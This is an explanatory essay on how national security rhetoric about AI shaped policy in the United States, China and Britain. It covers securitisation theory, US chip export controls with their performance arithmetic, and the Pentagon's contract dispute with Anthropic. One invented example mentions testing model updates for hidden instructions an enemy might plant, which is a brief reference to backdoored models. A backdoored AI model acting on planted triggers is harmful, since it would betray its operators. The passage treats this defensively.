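# How national security rhetoric about AI became policy in the United States, China and Britain

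## Security language about AI and the policy tools it can lead to

National security rhetoric about artificial intelligence (AI) is language in which officials present the technology as a contest between states, a weapon or a danger to the state. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) cites an example from the US Congress as early as autumn 2016, when Senator Ted Cruz warned against "ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence" to China and Russia. Such language was routine by January 2026, when Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the country "is in an AI arms race with China". That same month a fellow Republican, Blake Moore, said he was worried that everyone kept repeating the line, and asked "what strategies do we have?" The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February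 2025, citing "the risks AI poses to national security and crime". Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

Security language about AI starts to matter when a government ties it to a binding or practical policy tool, because a speech by itself restricts nobody. The tool might be a licence rule, a contract term, a classification decision or an agreement with a company. Some of these tools carry safety duties, such as testing a model, limiting its use, keeping a human in control, reporting incidents or fixing dangerous behaviour. A government can cite national security as a reason to impose such duties or to drop them.

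### What securitisation means

The usual theory of how security language leads to policy comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) treats security as a particular type of politics that can apply to a wide range of subjects. They define securitisation as presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures outside ordinary politics. A speaker with some authority declares a threat to the survival of a "referent object", the theorists' term for something worth protecting, which is often the state. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains room for an exceptional measure. If it refuses, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of terrorism, which kills far fewer people each year than traffic does but which governments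 have used to justify large-scale surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, uses France's response to the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 as a worked example. President François Hollande declared that "France is at war", described the Islamic State group as a threat to the whole world, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. In the following months, French security forces held controversial new powers at home. The theorists study how a description of danger came to justify those powers, and do not dispute that the attacks happened or that the group was dangerous. Likewise, a minister can be right about a danger from AI and still be securitising it.

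The Washington Examiner's *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) quotes with approval President Trump's phrase about American leadership in AI, "Whatever it takes". The phrase has the form of a securitising move, a claim that unusual means are justified. Whether it is more than that depends on who accepted the claim and what they then allowed.

It is hard to establish whether an attempt to present an issue as a security threat has worked, and scholars disagree on how to do it. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the theory, finds that the audience is one of the least developed parts of the original account. There may be several audiences, and they may disagree. Tony Blair failed to win over the British public before the 2003 invasion of Iraq but won the vote he needed in Parliament. One scholar in the review proposes treating a change in policy as the sign of success, though policies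 can change a little or a lot. Another shows that governments often use ordinary laws to build exceptional arrangements, such as waiting zones inside airports. Much AI policy is similar. Officials amend a licensing rule or add a clause to a contract, and anyone looking only for declared emergencies would miss these changes.

The review also points out that researchers have mostly studied securitisation that succeeded. Any set of cases chosen because a policy followed has the same bias. Such cases can show how security language connects to a decision, but not how often that language leads to no policy.

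### Threats, risks and races

Danger can enter politics in a calmer way too. Olaf Corry, in *Securitisation and riskification* (2012), separated talk of threats, which concerns direct causes of harm, from talk of risks, which concerns the conditions that make harm possible and favours long-term precaution. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, use a version of this distinction that also has a place for ordinary politics:

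| | Threat language | Risk language | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Direct harm to something valued, usually from an adversary | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem people can measure and adjust |
| What they ask for | Defence against an outside danger | Better governance and resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
| What they can justify | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |

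Officials freely mix the language of risk with the language of security. The British announcement of 2025 uses the word "risks" for dangers to national security and protection from crime. It also created a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office.

Race framing describes AI as a contest between states that one of them will win. It belongs with threat language because it needs a rival. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, traces the "arms race" to the naval competition between Britain and its European rivals in the late nineteenth century, then to German rearmament in the 1930s and later to nuclear weapons. People could count battleships or missiles in those races, but Lewis argues that AI has nothing similar to count, since it is a software tool that private firms build mainly for profit. He also argues that people who declare an arms race usually want more spending, a way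 to attack incumbents, or measures to reduce some danger.

*Mainframes*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers the phrase's earlier use in writing about AI. The study searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* published between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles that described AI as a competition grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most writers used the frame to explain the world. Among Americans who used it to push for change, most came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

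By 2026 both US parties were using the narrative of an AI race to argue for different policies. Guthrie made his January remark while his committee considered a bill to let the president waive environmental requirements for critical mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the same race in arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Industry uses the narrative too. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six Senate hearings at which witnesses, mostly from industry, cast rival approaches to regulation as "everything from infeasible to anti-American". Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call that people use the narrative "to unlock" policies that deserve evaluation on their own merits, including federal preemption of state laws, faster building of infrastructure,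 and export controls.

If officials can use the same phrase to justify waiving a rule or tightening one, the phrase predicts very little about policy, and finding it near a decision does not explain the decision. Governments also do not always act on such language. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Washington's conditional permission for Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

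### Two attempts to measure the language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations and experts, CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked up passages with 30 codes, drawn from securitisation theory and revised after a first reading, and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" was the most common code (1,367 uses), followed by "risk" (1,135). Other codes included "control" (659), "militarization" (575), "regulation" (457), "threat" (383) and "adversary" (255).

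"Regulation" coincided with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. Coders used "risk" about three times as often as "threat" overall, which explains only part of that gap. "Adversary" coincided with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. At least in these texts, talk of enemies and talk of regulation tended to occur in different places.

Regulation and militarization were concentrated in different documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" accounted for 20.32% of the codes applied to the text and "militarization" for 1.60%. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%. That report mentions China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think institutional mandate explains much of the contrast, because a security commission looks for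 adversaries. They also consider the politics of the administration in office, since most of the threat-heavy documents date from Trump's first term, but they call that evidence inconclusive. Most of the scientific statements in the collection were concerned with protecting humanity, while the commission was concerned with protecting the United States.

The article's sample of 25 texts is very small. It consists of government documents chosen because they discussed AI alongside national security, technological risks or emerging threats, which partly explains the high count for "security". Long documents also count for more than short ones in the totals. The order and the commission's report differ in author, purpose and date, so it is hard to tell which of these accounts for differences in their language. The article gives no measure of agreement between coders, and its texts stop in 2024.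 The evidence supports the modest finding that US bodies have spoken about AI and security in two distinguishable ways, but the counts cannot show whether either way of speaking caused a policy.

The second study compares governments. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, took official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and mapped which words cluster together. They name examples, such as the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but give no full list or number of documents. Their program moved a window of 15 words or fixed phrases through each collection and recorded which terms fell inside it together. The score for a pair of terms *x* and *y* is

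NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[ P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*)) ] / −log₂ P(*x*, *y*)

where P(*x*) is the share of windows containing *x* and P(*x*, *y*) the share containing both. A score of 0 means the two words meet as often as chance would have it, and 1 means they always appear together.

In the EU texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" (0.517). In the American texts, it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, the closest neighbour of *anquan* was "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation" (0.226). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use a shared word to mean different things: certifying a product in Europe, tuning a system to work reliably in the United States, and keeping social order in China.

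The American result rests on little text. The word "safety" appears 26 times in the US collection, against 154 in the European one and 196 for *anquan* in the Chinese. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, which is what a single use of the word would produce if a 15-word window moves along one word at a time. The European association with "health" rests on far more text. Guo and Zhang warn that policy documents describe an ideal and that enforcement may differ. But they go too far when they argue that different meanings of "safety" undercut explanations based on great-power rivalry, because two governments can mean different things by the word and still compete for the same chips. A Chinese rule about *anquan* may require testing, control of what a chatbot says about politics, or both, and the only way to know which is to read the text of the duty.

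### The tools

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, but governments mostly use less dramatic powers that they already have. GovAI's *AI Policy Levers* reviews ten tools that the US government could use for national security purposes and ranks them by likelihood of use. Federal research spending comes first, followed by restrictions on foreign investment and then export controls. Secrecy orders and the Defense Production Act rank lower. The list omits excluding a supplier and testing agreements with AI companies, two tools that have since become important.

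An *export licence* is government permission to send controlled goods, software or technical information to a foreign country or person. Officials can refuse it or grant it with conditions, which may be unrelated to the product's safety.

*Investment screening* lets a government review the purchase of a company, or of a stake in one, and block the deal or attach conditions to it.

A *procurement term* is a clause in a government purchasing contract. It binds the seller without any new law. It can require the seller to test a model or prohibit the seller from restricting how the government uses it.

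*Supplier exclusion* is related to the procurement term but harsher. In the United States, the government can exclude a company by designating it a supply-chain risk, which means finding that buying from it endangers government systems. The designation bars the company from certain contracts.

*Classification* restricts information by law to people with a security clearance. It can leave a safety requirement, such as a duty to test a model, in force while preventing anyone outside government from learning what the test was or whether the model passed.

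A *testing agreement* gives a government body access to a company's models, often to test them before public release. These are usually frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The testers are the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. If no statute backs the agreement, its force depends on the company's continued consent.

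### How to tell whether the language mattered

Four questions help connect a piece of rhetoric to one of these tools: whether the language came before the decision, whether the decision cited it, what else could explain the decision, and what happened to safety requirements.

Timing can more easily rule out the idea that rhetoric led to a policy than establish it. If officials settled on a rule before anyone described the danger, the description is a justification after the fact. But Washington and Beijing have used hostile language about each other for so long that nearly every recent AI measure comes after some of it. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026), which used a language model to classify more than 100,000 US and Chinese documents on all subjects, dates Washington's lasting turn to adversarial language to March 2018 and Beijing's to May 2019. Earlier rhetoric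 is therefore weak evidence of influence on a measure unless it is specific to that measure and close to it in time.

A citation of national security in the decision itself is better evidence than a speech, but where a statute grants a power only on national security grounds, officials will cite those grounds whatever their motive. Other motives are often plausible. Meeks accused the Trump administration of using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China". Lobbying by companies, or retaliation against one of them, can also lead to a decision that officials justify on security grounds. A real change in what models can do is the most difficult alternative explanation, because it may cause both the alarm and the rule. If a new model can break into computer networks, officials may both talk about the danger and restrict the model because of that ability, in which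 case the talk did not produce the restriction.

Answering the last question requires two terms. *Crowding out* occurs when a security argument leads a government to drop, weaken or never adopt a safety requirement. *Enabling* occurs when a security argument leads to a safety requirement that would probably not otherwise exist.

Security language about AI could plausibly lead to either deregulation or stronger safeguards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they treat choices that allow several legitimate answers as "binary questions of national survival" and reject regulation almost automatically. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, by contrast, describe how a government acting for its own security can make others safer too. In one example, a government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons makes developers limit what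 their models can do in biology, which also protects other countries. In another, the motive is rivalry with China. A government orders companies to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that China cannot copy them, which also keeps them from criminals. In their view, the outcome depends less on whom a government sets out to protect than on how it describes the threat and which measures it picks. That seems right, and it means one has to read the measures to tell which outcome the security language led to.

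Applying either term requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the duty in Biden's order to report training processes and test results resembles standard practice in the drug and aviation industries, where no securitisation was needed. People may therefore credit a security argument for a rule that ordinary politics would have produced. Crowding out is even harder to detect when a government never adopts the requirement, because the only trace may be an abandoned draft or a failed bill.

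It also helps to score AI policies separately on safety and national security, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) does, along with civil rights, antitrust and industrial policy. A single text can then score high on both safety and security. These scores measure a policy's emphasis, not its effects, which can also point in both directions within one document.

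In an invented example, a defence ministry wants a frontier model to identify vehicles in satellite images. The minister tells parliament that a hostile state will have such a system within a year, and two months later the ministry signs a contract that cites this danger. One clause requires government testers to examine every update for hidden instructions that an enemy might have planted. No such duty existed before, and the ministry had twice refused to pay for one. Another clause waives the ministry's rule that an analyst must confirm each identification, because confirmation is too slow. The security argument has enabled one safety requirement and crowded out another. If a draft from the previous year, written before anyone had mentioned the hostile state, already waived the analyst's check to save money, the waiver would no longer count as crowding out, even though the signed contract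 gives the enemy as the reason for both clauses. The testing clause would still count as enabling.

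## US export controls on AI chips for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and officials have cited national security both when tightening the restrictions and when loosening them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the best-known case for tightening on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described an older "sliding scale" policy, under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it should now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also said sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and argued from this that export controls could harm an adversary as well as prevent misuse.

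The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing inside the Commerce Department, issued the new controls three weeks later, on 7 October, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau required a licence for any chip above a set performance level going to China. It would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse them. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and the help that Americans could give to Chinese factories making the most advanced chips. The bureau acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It skipped the usual period for public comment on new technology controls, citing an "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions".

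Sullivan and the bureau gave different reasons for controlling the same chips. Sullivan argued for keeping a lead, while the bureau cited the chips' use in military planning, autonomous weapons, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. In its background statement, the bureau mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 but did not say how far ahead the United States should be.

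In practice the rule still did much of what Sullivan wanted. Many earlier controls applied only when an exporter knew that a product was meant for a forbidden military use. The bureau argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian research to defence work, made such uses too hard to identify, so it restricted chip exports to the whole country. The bureau also treated China's ability to make such chips at home as a danger in itself. A fixed performance limit also widens the gap between the two countries' chips over time, because American buyers move on to better ones while Chinese buyers are held to the same limit.

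Sullivan's speech probably did not cause the rule. In late August 2022 the government had already told Nvidia, the company that designs most AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its two best chips to China. Sullivan was explaining a policy already under way. Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, confirmed the link between the speech and the policy a week before the rule, when he told an audience at Brookings (2022) that the speech set out "our overall approach to technology competition".

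### How the performance limit works

Under the 2022 limit, a chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more on a measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, legal versions for China that kept most of the processing power but had slower connections.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. As JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains, the bureau dropped the connection speed test and added one for "performance density". The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the purpose as stopping buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. The main measure became *total processing performance* (TPP):

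TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second at its peak. Each consists of one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. Manufacturers' data sheets already count the two steps separately, so for a figure from a data sheet the formula becomes simpler:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

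Bit length is how many bits the chip uses for each number it multiplies. Most chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length corrects for this. The bureau uses the highest score a chip reaches at any bit length.

Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its H100. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the apparent speed. The bureau does not count sparsity, so it uses 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit. The 16-bit calculation gives the same result, since the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under half the limit.

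| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Below 4,800 (2023 limit) | Below 21,000 (2026 limit for case-by-case review) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | No | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | No | No |

The H20 also had to pass the density test, which divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, the 2023 rule has a lower band of controls for chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls just outside both ranges, evidently because Nvidia built it to fit the rule. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9.

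TPP measures only processing performance. Running a trained model also depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100, at about 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. The H20 could therefore still be very useful to a Chinese AI company, even though its TPP is less than half the permitted score.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the bureau extended its controls from China to the rest of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let close allies buy chips almost freely, set quotas for most other countries, and kept the ban for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, summarized the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those who would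 accept "certain safety and security mitigations".

The rule was also the first to control AI models. It created an entry in the export list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly what 20,000 H100s can do in five months at 40% of their peak speed. The entry applied only to models whose developers keep the weights private. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, and companies from allied countries that stored them abroad would have had to meet standards of physical and computer security. Operators of large foreign data centres faced similar standards. Most duties were to begin on 15 May 2025 and the rest in January 2026.

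Two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and foreign governments had objected to it. The bureau argued that it would stifle American innovation and offend dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier, and promised a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies then spent a year and a half unsure which parts of the old rule still applied. The bureau formally removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, only in November 2026.

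The new administration did keep a companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise.

### From the H20 ban to the sale of the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip with comparable memory or connection speed, to China. It said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July the government reversed itself and promised licences, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

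In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has almost seven times the total processing performance of the H20. He said the conditions would protect national security and the government would collect 25%.

The resulting rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Buyers must screen their own customers and block unauthorised remote use, and applicants must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent American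 laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.

The new review policy covers only chips exported from the United States, although the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. A shipment directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, where the government can charge a 25% import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so collecting the money through an import tariff is easier to defend in court.

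Washington licensed a growing number of Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). Beijing had begun to require its own import approvals. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

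By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing was holding up the chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In mid-November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason.

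### The rules in force since November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent the advanced chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing could therefore train models on Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre.

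A rule in force since 19 November narrows this opening. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. That is about 758 H100s or H200s, at 15,832 TPP each. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot stay under the limit by spreading chips across them. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule does not cover smaller amounts of computing, although some news reports called it a ban on serving Chinese customers.

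The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely transit points for smuggling. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bureau wrote that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. The 2022 rule focused on weapons and surveillance, but by 2026 the bureau was targeting model training in its own right.

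In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made the unusual admission that its rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

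### Why one argument supported both denial and sale

The Biden and Trump administrations invoked nearly the same goal for opposite policies. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, and the January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". The bureau exempted that rule from Trump's general order on cutting regulation, on the ground that its main direct benefit was "to improve national security".

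They could do so because there are at least two ways to measure a lead: by the difference in computing power between the two countries, or by the world's dependence on American technology. Every H200 sold to China shrinks the lead in computing power but may increase that dependence. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology while keeping the best chips at home. This approach is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had declared obsolete. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial version of the argument in April 2026, saying that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

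Beijing's behaviour lends some support to the argument for selling chips to China. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. If Chinese officials believe American chips slow their domestic industry, Lutnick's theory is more than an excuse. But a policy of creating dependence can fail when the other government anticipates it.

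But the security arguments cannot explain the timing. The administration treated the H20 as too dangerous to sell in April 2025 and acceptable in July, although the chip had not changed. A payment of 15% or 25% to the US government also does not make a chip less useful to a Chinese weapons designer. Trade bargaining explains the reversal better. Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, and the H200 announcement followed a summit. Gregory Meeks's complaint that the administration was using export controls as a bargaining chip in tariff talks fits both decisions.

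Trade concerns may also have delayed enforcement. When asked about the Megaspeed dispute, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

The evidence for lobbying is also strong. Reuters reports that Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision. Inside Commerce, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year. Lobbying and bargaining could reinforce each other, since Trump could offer Xi the sale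 that Nvidia wanted as a concession.

Neither explains the November 2026 rule as easily. The administration issued it on the day Trump left for Asia, expecting to meet Xi, and it hurt Nvidia. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may well explain why the rule came out that week, but it is less likely to explain the contents, because the text runs to 132 pages, lawyers had long expected it, and the House had already passed a bill to control remote access. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, seemed to accept the change, saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

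### Smuggling, rented chips and Chinese models

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. That was hard to believe even then, and it became less credible in June, when Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May.

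Megaspeed is the largest known case of suspected chip smuggling, though nobody has proved how many chips it diverted, if any. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the company and Nvidia. The US Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation. Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia and perhaps onward, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips then left the country. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a given chip was smuggled or merely rented out.

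It is similarly uncertain which chips Chinese companies use to train their models. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed into China. It does not describe the signs, so the claim deserves caution. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer quoted in the article, says the training may have happened in data centres outside China. In that case the companies may have broken no rule at the time. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions in the November rule about the legality of such earlier arrangements "contestable".

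The controls have not stopped China from building strong models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to stay within the 2022 limit. This is stronger evidence against the way Washington drew that limit than against limits in general. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the same year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls, so supporters and critics can both cite that figure.

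American officials increasingly blame distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, rather than chips. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The method is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July.

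People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed American official who said that Washington considers it the main reason the Chinese have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors. If the official is right, stricter chip rules would not address the main problem, because a company can collect answers from an American model without owning any restricted chips. The abandoned control on model weights would not have helped either, because distillation uses a model's output and does not require access to its weights.

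### Effects on safety requirements

None of the chip rules from 2022 to 2026 sets conditions on how a model behaves. A Chinese buyer of H200s does not have to test its models for dangerous abilities, keep a human in control or report accidents. The laboratory tests in the January 2026 rule check the chip's speed. The customer checks in that rule and the November rule cover who uses the computing power and where those users are headquartered. These checks could keep a hostile military from training a dangerous model, but they do not limit what a company that passes them can train.

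The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to a safety requirement. It would have required developers to guard model weights, which doesn't make a model itself safer but keeps thieves from copying it and removing its safeguards. The bureau justified this duty on security grounds, and no ordinary American law imposed anything similar on developers, so the rule would have been a case of enabling if it had taken effect. Dropping it is a weaker example of crowding out. The administration spoke of American leadership in AI when it dropped the rule, but it complained specifically about the burden on companies and the insult to friendly countries, and most of the objections concerned chip quotas. The duty to protect weights was dropped with the rest of the rule, and the bureau did not replace it with a separate one. In June 2026, the US government found another way to apply export powers to models and used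 them against two of Anthropic's.

Supporters of the chip controls sometimes argue that the controls help safety indirectly, because a developer with a comfortable lead can spend longer on testing. That is plausible, but it depends on American developers using the extra time for testing, and the chip rules don't require them to.

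## Pentagon contract terms and the dispute with Anthropic

Unlike the chip rules, a purchasing contract can limit how a buyer uses a model. In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years and bring AI into work across the department.

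Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these two limits as a danger at the time. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

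### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that used the language of races and war. He called for "Military AI Dominance", said that "speed wins", and demanded a "wartime approach" to whatever slowed the military down, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. He wanted suppliers to be able to deliver their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release.

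He also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services. Under that wording, a supplier can no longer forbid a use that the law allows. The remaining limits are the Constitution, statutes, the laws of war and the department's own rules.

Hegseth left the status of those internal rules unclear. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interprets the wording to mean that AI need only meet the ordinary legal standard for using force, not the stricter one of "meaningful human control". But Hegseth did not rescind the department's stated preference for such control, so commanders could reach different conclusions about what they may do. The strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI.

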